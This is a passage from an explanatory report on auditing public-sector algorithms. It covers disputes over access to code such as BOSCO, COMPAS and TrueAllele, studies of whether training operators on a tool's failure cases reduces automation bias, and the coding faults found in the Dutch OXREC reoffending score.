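Other agencies have continued to resist. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant to Civio to record how agencies avoid following the ruling and to choose two or three cases to take to court. In Galicia, the regional government and the regional transparency commission have refused to share the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), they argue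 that publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems.

The BOSCO judgment makes a vague security claim hard to defend, but it does not settle the Galician case, because courts must weigh the interests again in each case. There may also be no rules like BOSCO's eligibility rules to check a job-matching model against. If so, Civio would learn less from the model alone than from records of who was matched with which jobs.

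### Private vendors and criminal cases

The investment argument is stronger for a private company. A vendor may spend years developing a formula that a competitor could copy quickly. Copyright would stop the competitor from copying the vendor's code but not from using the ideas in it, so companies rely on secrecy. Once a trade secret is public, its owner can't make it secret again. If governments insisted on publication, some vendors might sell only to private customers, and public services could end up with worse tools.

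Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish the code, but a much weaker reason not to show it to an auditor who has promised secrecy and does not work for a competitor. Two American criminal cases illustrate the difference.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool sold by Northpointe. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the tool weighed his answers. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

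The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the scores came from public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check, and that he could dispute the scores with other evidence. The sentencing judge had also given reasons for the sentence that did not depend on the score. The court did not require Northpointe to disclose its method, but it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Any sentencing report that includes the score must also carry a written warning. Among other things, the warning must state that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders too high.

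The court's reasoning about inputs is weak. An offender in the Netherlands could have confirmed that every fact entered into OXREC was correct and still received a score calculated with the wrong formula. The required warning amounts to very brief operator training, and it tells judges that the score may be wrong but not in which cases.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court did order access. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City, relying on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a particular person. Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code to contest the program's reliability at a pretrial hearing. TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. The trial judge had sided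 with the company.

The appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code is entitled to examine it under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. To judge that need, a court should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; and how the company's property can be protected. The defence was also entitled to documents about the program's design, testing, reported bugs and changes. The judges took into account faults in similar software, such as a coding fault in STRmix that had affected results in 60 criminal cases in Australia.

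These rulings do not directly contradict each other. Pickett's lawyers made a specific, expert-backed request for evidence before a trial at which the state had to prove guilt. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the Wisconsin court was deciding whether his sentence was lawful. But *Pickett* is the more useful precedent for auditing because it treats secrecy as a reason to control access, whereas the Wisconsin court let the secrecy stand and tried to limit the harm.

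Agencies can also choose not to buy a secret tool. In the Houston teacher-scoring case, a federal judge suggested that the remedy for unfair secret scoring was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The English Court of Appeal similarly found in *Bridges*, a case on police facial recognition, that a manufacturer's confidentiality did not excuse the police from their duty to check for bias.

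### Gaming the score

The gaming argument for limiting access is strongest for tools that look for deliberate wrongdoing. If a benefits agency checks every claim above €1,000 and the rule becomes public, a fraudster will claim €990. If Dutch police published the profiles in iTrechter, criminals could change their cars or routes. Honest people may lose too, because those who can pay for advice learn how to present themselves, and the measures then predict less well.

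*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), by the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, argues that such gaming is possible in far fewer situations than agencies claim. A person has to be able to change the input, and the change has to make the decision less accurate. Nobody can alter their age or past convictions to lower a risk score. A student who learns that DEWS counts attendance can come to school more often, which is what the school wants. Answers to a questionnaire are easier to manipulate. OXREC takes account of alcohol misuse, for example, so an offender who knows this has a reason to hide a drinking problem.

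The risk of gaming would have been a poor reason to withhold BOSCO's code. The eligibility rules are already public, so a would-be cheat should learn nothing new from the code unless it departs from the law.

Where gaming is a real danger, an agency can reduce it by adding random checks. If the benefits agency also checks a random 5% of claims below €1,000, a fraudster who submits 20 of them has about a 64% chance of at least one check. Keeping the rule secret may protect less than it appears to, because a gang that submits hundreds of claims can work out the threshold by trial and error, while an honest person who applies once cannot.

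These concerns do not justify refusing a confidential audit, because the auditor can examine the €1,000 rule and publish its error rates without disclosing the figure.

### Private records and small budgets

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit access to data than to code. The Tribunal Supremo found that BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data, so privacy was no direct reason to withhold it. Some machine-learning models, however, can reproduce parts of the data they were trained on. An auditor measuring error rates also needs outcome data, which may include diagnoses, convictions or family histories. Removing names does not always protect people's identities. If a school has only one student of a particular age and ethnicity, anyone who knows the school can identify that student.

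The people in these records are often those the audit is meant to protect, and they may never have agreed to let an outsider read their files. That is a reason to restrict how auditors work, but refusing auditors the records altogether would leave the same people exposed to errors that nobody can measure. An auditor can analyse the data on the agency's computers, with names removed, and take away only tables of counts. The agency can check those tables first and suppress any figure based on only a few people.

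Cost is a harder problem. If an audit of a dropout-risk score cost $100,000, a district with 500 students would have to spend $200 per student, money that could otherwise pay for counselors. The district might reasonably stop using the tool and go back to informal judgments, which are no easier to audit. It would also have too few students to compare error rates between groups reliably.

If 100 such districts bought the same tool and shared the audit, each would pay $1,000, or $2 per student. A shared audit works well for finding coding faults, which are the same wherever the same version is used. It works less well for measuring accuracy, which can vary from place to place, as it did for the sepsis model at Michigan and Emory. Small agencies would still have to record outcomes and pool them, and pooling raises the privacy problem again. Publishing code costs an agency less because groups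 like Civio will examine some of it at their own expense, but no one is required to examine a small district's software.

Vendors' and agencies' usual objections therefore apply mainly to publication, whereas privacy and cost apply mainly to audits.

| Objection | Public release of the code | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's investment | Strong for private products; weak for software the state wrote for its own use | Weak if the auditor has no ties to a competitor |
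| Attacks on the system | Some force, especially if the tool connects to sensitive databases | Slight: the auditor's copy could leak |
| Gaming | Strong if people can cheaply change inputs in ways that mislead the tool | Little, if the report leaves out the exploitable details |
| Privacy of records | Usually weak, except for models that can reproduce their training data | Serious when the auditor needs outcome data |
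| Cost | Usually low | Serious for small agencies |

### Access with conditions

Several arrangements short of publication give an auditor access while limiting what can leak. A court can punish an expert who breaks a protective order like the one in *Pickett*. Such orders have already helped to expose a fault. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to give a defence expert the code of its DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not know about.

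That case also exposed the arrangement's main weakness, because the protective order prevented Adams from discussing the code publicly even though the laboratory had used the program in many other people's cases. The judge lifted the order in 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked for the code to be made public. A better order would protect the code but let the expert report any fault to everyone it might have affected. Protective orders also depend on a lawsuit, and most people scored by a school or hospital will never bring one.

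A secure review room avoids the need for a lawsuit. The auditor reads the code on a computer that is not connected to the internet and cannot take a copy away. But the rules of the room matter a great deal. Before the *Pickett* ruling, Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence inspect its code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes and accepting liability of $1 million for a breach of confidentiality. The company's founder estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and gave this as a reason why inspection was unnecessary. The estimate better supports letting reviewers search and run the code as well as read it.

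Accreditation is a way to decide whom to trust. A public body could license auditors, require them to be competent and free of conflicts of interest, and withdraw the licence of anyone who leaks a secret. Vendors would then not have to negotiate with every researcher who asks. But accredited auditors could come to depend on the vendors who hire them, or the licensing body could shut out critics. Civio had no licence when it reported BOSCO's errors, so accreditation should add to the public's right to ask for information, not replace it.

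All these arrangements are easier to secure before an agency buys a tool than after. Brauneis and Goodman urged agencies to use their contracts to make vendors create and disclose the necessary records. Amsterdam's standard contract terms for algorithms similarly let a supplier keep commercially sensitive details from the public but require it to open them to an audit.

A useful contract would let an auditor chosen by the agency run the tool, read the code and keep testing after each update. It would require the vendor to store old versions, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision made two years earlier. It would also bar the vendor from blocking publication of the findings. The agency should own the scores and outcome records, because a vendor that holds them can obstruct an audit even after agreeing to show its code. A large buyer such as a state can insist on these terms. A single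 school district may have to negotiate jointly with other districts or use a contract that the state has already negotiated.

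## Does teaching operators a tool's failure cases improve their decisions?

Agencies usually count on operators to catch the errors that remain after an audit. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. An operator who overrides a tool can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Training improves decisions only if it helps operators catch more errors than it leads them to add.

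### When overriding a tool helps

Suppose that a tool errs in a share *e* of cases. The operator corrects a share *h* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − h) is the errors the operator missed, and (1 − e)f is the errors the operator added. The operator lowers the error rate only if

h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

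A tool that errs in 10% of cases produces nine correct outputs for every wrong one. Overrides therefore reduce the error rate only if the operator is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. An operator who corrects 30% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs is only six times as likely, and raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

A general warning to be careful can increase errors. If it doubled both the share of errors that the operator corrected, to 60%, and the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly changed, to 10%, the overall error rate would rise to 13%.

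Now suppose the operator knows that the tool is weak in one kind of case. These cases make up 10% of the total, and the tool errs in 40% of them. The table covers 1,000 cases and assumes that the operator again corrects 30% of the tool's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs.

| | Cases | Tool's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
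| Weak area | 100 | 40 | 12 | 3 | 31 |
| Everywhere else | 900 | 60 | 18 | 42 | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |

An operator who overrides the tool only in its weak area ends up with 31 errors there and the tool's own 60 elsewhere. The total is 91 errors, or 9.1%, although the operator is no more skilled than before. For overrides to reduce errors, the operator must be more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one in the weak area, and more than 14 times as likely elsewhere.

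The case for teaching operators a tool's failure cases, and not just general caution, depends on the errors being concentrated in cases operators can recognise and on operators having other information to use. If a dropout score were unreliable for students who had just moved to the state, a counselor who knew this would still have to find out how a particular student was doing.

The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. A hospital might accept a higher error rate if the extra errors were needless examinations and the nurses caught more cases of sepsis.

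Better tools are harder to improve on. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, overriding it improves accuracy only if the operator is more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found signs of this problem in a trial with 50 American physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who could consult a large language model scored a median of 76% on written cases, against 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' answers. Written cases favour the model, however, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts.

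### Three kinds of training

Agencies use "training" to mean different things. *General AI literacy* means learning how such tools work and that they can be wrong. A *list of known failure cases* identifies where a particular tool is unreliable. In *practice on failures*, operators work through cases the tool gets wrong and then learn the right answers.

A literacy course might teach a nurse using the sepsis model that the model learned from past patients' records. A failure list would include first-hour scores calculated without a blood count. In a practice session, the nurse would review old cases, including some in which the patient had sepsis but no alert sounded.

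A literacy course will probably raise both *h* and *f*, because it does not teach the nurse which scores to doubt. A list of the tool's failure cases gives the nurse a reason to raise *h* in those cases. But people don't always act on what they know, and the argument for practice is that it changes what they do.

### Meeting a failure in training

Some of the clearest evidence for practice comes from experiments in Berlin with a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise the spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students,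 the aid also failed during training, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the trained students also missed it. Experiencing a single real failure seems to have helped the warned students about as much as the training had helped the others.

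The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid gave no alert. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function an aid performs. Similarly, a nurse who has practised only on false sepsis alerts may be no better at noticing a patient with sepsis when no alert sounds.

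These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment, with 88 students, on the same simulation (*Misuse of automation*, 2010). They again warned everyone to cross-check. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times beforehand made no significant difference.

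Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Most of the five seem not to have taken in what they read. An agency that judges its staff's vigilance by logging which records they open would have counted all five as careful.

In the simulation, the readings show whether a diagnosis is right, so extra checking takes time but should seldom turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A counselor has no such readings to check a dropout score against, so greater suspicion could easily lead to more needless overrides. The students also took the test soon after seeing the failures, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts for months.

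In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Manzey also co-authored the Berlin experiments. Their results are compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, because some of the students who had encountered failures still repeated the same mistake.

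Professional experience does not remove the bias either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' trust in the system, so they saw no early failures.

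### Teaching people where a tool is weak

The students in Berlin learned that an aid could fail, but not in which cases. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people which cases an AI gets wrong. They recruited 150 online workers, in three groups of 50, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, a worker could type an answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

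One of three groups worked through nine teaching questions. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, and wrote themselves a rule about when to rely on the AI. An ideal rule would be "AI is bad at soccer". They then answered 15 questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. A second group received no teaching, and the third received a different form of it, which worked less well.

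The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched the correct answer. Overall, workers who had the nine-question lesson scored 58.2 and those without teaching scored 57.6, which is no real difference. The taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). However, the comparison put the taught workers at a disadvantage, because they had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it, while untaught workers could see it first.

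Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate rules. Those 25 scored 62.8, while the other 25 scored 53.5. More attentive people may both write better rules and answer questions better, which could explain some of the gap. Even workers with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

The failure cases of real tools may be harder to teach than those in this simulation. Mozannar and colleagues had first analysed a leading question-answering model and found only a few small areas where its errors were concentrated. If the weak area in the arithmetic above covered 1% of cases instead of 10%, teaching it would reduce the error rate only from 10% to 9.91%.

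In later work, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected people's answers with and without help from real AI tools. They then used software to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they should not have, or ignored it when they should have used it. A language model wrote a short description of each group, and new participants studied these descriptions and examples before starting the task.

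The main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. There were about 50 participants in each condition.

| Who decided | Traffic lights: correct answers | Exam questions: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no teaching | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |

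In the traffic-light task, people who had not been taught the AI's weak areas did slightly worse with its help than people or the AI did alone, while those who had been taught did better than both. Mozannar and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people with AI help had not outperformed whichever of the two was better alone. Participants who learned weak areas chosen by a competing method reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no teaching. But the difference between that and the other taught group's 82.6% could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much the choice of weak areas mattered.

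Teaching people the AI's failure cases made no difference on the exam questions. The AI was GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. Its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which may already have helped people recognize when to doubt it. People alone were also 20 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so they were less able to improve on its answers.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found little sign that people learn a tool's weak spots by using it. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but whether those errors fell on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. They seem to have become more cautious in general, which can do more harm than good when a tool is wrong 10% of the time. Half of the workers taught in Mozannar's study also failed to draw the right lesson from well-chosen examples,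 so an instructor should probably state the failure case outright and then give practice on it.

### Doctors with general AI training

The best-known recent trial of trained professionals concerns general AI literacy. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases.

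Independent physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and sensible next steps. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the group given some wrong advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

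Wrong advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), every participant took it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. The course also taught critical evaluation in general, so the result is weak evidence about teaching specific failure cases.

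There was also no group without AI advice. Physicians who received a wrong suggestion did not get the right one that the other group received, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

That gap matters to a hospital deciding whether to use such a tool, because it needs to know whether physicians do better with the tool, errors included, than without it. The tool's advice contained planted errors in three of the trial's six cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If the unadjusted loss of 11.6 points came entirely from those three cases, physicians lost about 23 points on each. With a tool that gave equally bad advice in one case out of ten, they would lose about 2 points on average compared with a tool that was always right. Such a tool could still be worth using if its good advice helped enough in the other nine cases.

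Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of benefit and harm in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. AI helped most when a student's own diagnoses were weakest, but the students did not reliably distinguish helpful suggestions from harmful ones. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining coursework on AI's limits with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

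### Warnings attached to individual cases

A different approach is to warn operators when they make a decision, so that they don't have to remember a list. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians needed at least ten hours of training on language models to take part, according to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was again seriously wrong in three.

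Half of the physicians also saw a two-part cue. One part showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. The other showed a rating of its advice on the case at hand, both as a number and as a green, yellow or red light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be slight or large.

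Because everyone in the trial had training, it tests what a cue adds to training, not whether a cue can replace training. It also tested the cue's two parts, the overall accuracy figure and the rating for each case, together, so it can't separate their effects. The rating for each case seems more useful, since a physician can't tell from a single overall figure which of the six answers to doubt.

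The cue depends on the other models detecting the error. They are likely to detect a planted error, but a natural error may come from a misconception that all the models share, and then the light would be green despite the error.

As with sepsis alerts, a larger share of the warnings will be false when wrong advice is rare. For example, if a red light appeared for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, 89% of red lights would be justified when half the advice is wrong, as in the trial. If only a tenth of the advice were wrong, 47% would be justified, and physicians might learn to ignore the light.

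Mozannar and colleagues had less success with on-screen prompts. In their traffic-light task, people who received both the teaching and live recommendations on when to use the AI scored 79.9%, compared with 82.6% for those who received only the teaching. On the exam questions, scores were about 5 percentage points lower with recommendations alone, although the difference could be due to chance. An agency should therefore test on-screen warnings on its own staff before relying on them.

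### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared people with and without relevant training. They surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where AI is part of the curriculum. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on three features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

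In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated that these rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in trials where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and performance in practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training explains the result, since people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys also took place in different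 years, 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between.

The formula requires *f* as well as *h*, but the comparison is less informative about *f* than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with algorithmic advice in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it appears to count trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. A cadet who keeps a right answer in such a trial hasn't rejected good advice, so the figures probably can't show whether the cadets were too stubborn.

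Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public barely reacted to the difference. Trained operators may therefore use information about how well a tool has been tested, if the agency gives it to them. Relying on the testing information did not help in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right.

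### What training needs from the workplace

Working conditions can cancel out the benefits of good training, which mainly gives operators the knowledge to recognise a problem. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow an account in which an overseer needs that knowledge as well as the power to intervene, self-control (which a tired person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly.

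The most obvious constraint is time. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people monitor automation badly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a nurse with several patients, and that practice alone does not solve this. Wrong advice misled some of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

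Operators also need authority to override the tool, which the electricity companies' staff using BOSCO did not have. Less formal pressure can also discourage overrides. If an operator must write a justification for every override but none for accepting the score, accepting is easier at the end of a long day. The agency could instead ask for brief reasons for a random sample of overrides and acceptances, and make clear that operators will not be penalized for honest overrides that turn out to be wrong.

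It also matters whether operators record their own judgment before or after they see the score. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, people answered before they saw the advice. If a school did the same, the counselor would record an opinion of a student, open the score and then make a final decision. The school could later use these records to count how often the score had changed a right opinion into a wrong one, and the reverse. If the counselor sees the score first, nobody can tell whether a counselor who agrees with it reached that opinion independently. But recording an opinion first takes time, and people may cling to it when the tool is right. This method would suit a yearly review of students better than a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

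The hardest condition to meet is *feedback on outcomes*. In the simulated spacecraft, an undetected fault caused visible trouble within minutes, and one such experience made most students more watchful. Mozannar and colleagues did not expect operators to receive feedback once a tool was in use, so they put it in a separate teaching phase. For a dropout score, that phase could use the records of students who entered ninth grade five years ago. Counselors would see each student's record and score, decide what they would have done, and then learn whether the student graduated.

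If the tool is wrong in half of the practice cases but only 10% of real ones, counselors may learn to override it too often. Trainers can include extra failures, as long as they tell counselors the real error rate and also include cases in which overriding the tool would be a mistake.

Practice cases go out of date as well. A new version of a tool may fail in different places, and a list of failures compiled in Michigan may not apply to a hospital in Georgia. Someone has to keep checking the tool against local outcomes and updating the training. Agencies should also check how well staff perform without the tool, because people who rely on it for years may lose the skill they need to override it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that studies rarely measure this loss of skill.

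## What happened when courts and probation services relied on risk scores?

The three Dutch probation organisations adopted OXREC, Oxford University's reoffending score, in 2018. Officers complete it for every suspect or offender on whom they advise a prosecutor or court. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool between January and October 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, found that the software had never calculated the score OXREC's developers intended.

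### From 13 answers to a percentage

The officer answers questions about 13 characteristics, including age, sex, past violence, income, drug misuse and the person's neighbourhood. Each answer has a weight. For violent reoffending, the software subtracts 1.364 if the person is a woman and adds 0.4117 if the person misuses drugs. It then converts the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For general reoffending, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and anything higher as high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

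The developers calculated the weights from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) explains that with this method people choose the characteristics, and the computer calculates only how much weight each one gets. The resulting model is much easier to understand than a neural network.

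Before the launch, the developers tested OXREC on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overstated their risk, so the developers reduced everyone's predictions by the same factor. This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights in place. If unemployment were a weaker predictor in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for example, the tool would still overstate the risk of unemployed people relative to everyone else.

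The tool also ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 68% of the time in the Netherlands and 75% in Sweden, compared with 50% expected by chance. One possible reason for the difference is that the Dutch version defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, having a job in Sweden meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children.

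Seena Fazel, who led OXREC's development, disputes that the tool relies on old Swedish data. NL Times (2026) quotes him as saying that the developers revised the model for Dutch use and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Both accounts are partly right, since the overall level of the predictions was adjusted to Dutch data but the weights still come from the Swedish data.

### Three faults in the software

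The inspectors read the program's code, its design document and its version history. They found three faults that had been present since 2018.

The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so prisoners received scores that were too low and non-prisoners received scores that were too high. The software also wrongly treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as a non-prisoner. For these people the two errors cancelled out, and the software used the correct formula.

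| Time in detention | Formula intended | Formula the software used | Formula if someone repaired only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Non-prisoner | Prisoner: score too high | Non-prisoner: correct |
| Under six months | Prisoner | Prisoner: correct by accident | Non-prisoner: score too low |
| Six months or more | Prisoner | Non-prisoner: score too low | Prisoner: correct |

The scenario in the last column is a real possibility. The probation services repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament from state secretary Rutte. Rutte mentioned other adjustments but did not say whether they included the six-month rule. If they did not, the repair introduced an error for people with short detentions. A few test cases, one for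 each row of the table, would show whether this happened.

The third fault was that the software gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 when predicting general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. In a Cox model, the software's weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by about 1.67, rather than about 1.77. A drug user whose score should have been 35% would have received a score one or two percentage points lower.

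Some of the distortion came from design decisions rather than coding. The original model had two more characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The probation services dropped migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity. The developers then gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background, instead of recalculating the other weights without it. This works for the average of a large group, but it is wrong for each individual, who either has such a background or doesn't.

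The Dutch data had no information on severe mental illness, so the tool scores everyone as if they had none. An officer who knows that a person has psychosis cannot enter it, so that person's score comes out too low.

### What the 21% figure measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the intended model and once with the model as the probation services had built it. They then counted how often the risk category differed.

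| Category given by the faulty version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, scores that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and scores that were too high by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less.

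The 21% can't be applied directly to real people, because the simulation gave every combination the same weight, however rare. A wealthy married woman who had served more than two years for violence counted as much as a single unemployed man awaiting trial for theft. The figure therefore doesn't establish that roughly 9,000 people a year were put in the wrong category, which is what 21% of about 43,500 annual uses would suggest. It also doesn't confirm the claim in Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* that the probation services had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of their advice.

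An invented example shows how much this could matter. The questionnaire has four options for length of detention, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation included each option equally often, three-quarters of the people in it had spent at least six months in detention. Suppose the faults put 25% of those people in the wrong category, and 10% of everyone else. The simulation would then show about 21% of people in the wrong category overall. If only a tenth of the real people had been in detention that long, the true share would be 11.5%. Under other assumptions, the true share could be higher than 21%.

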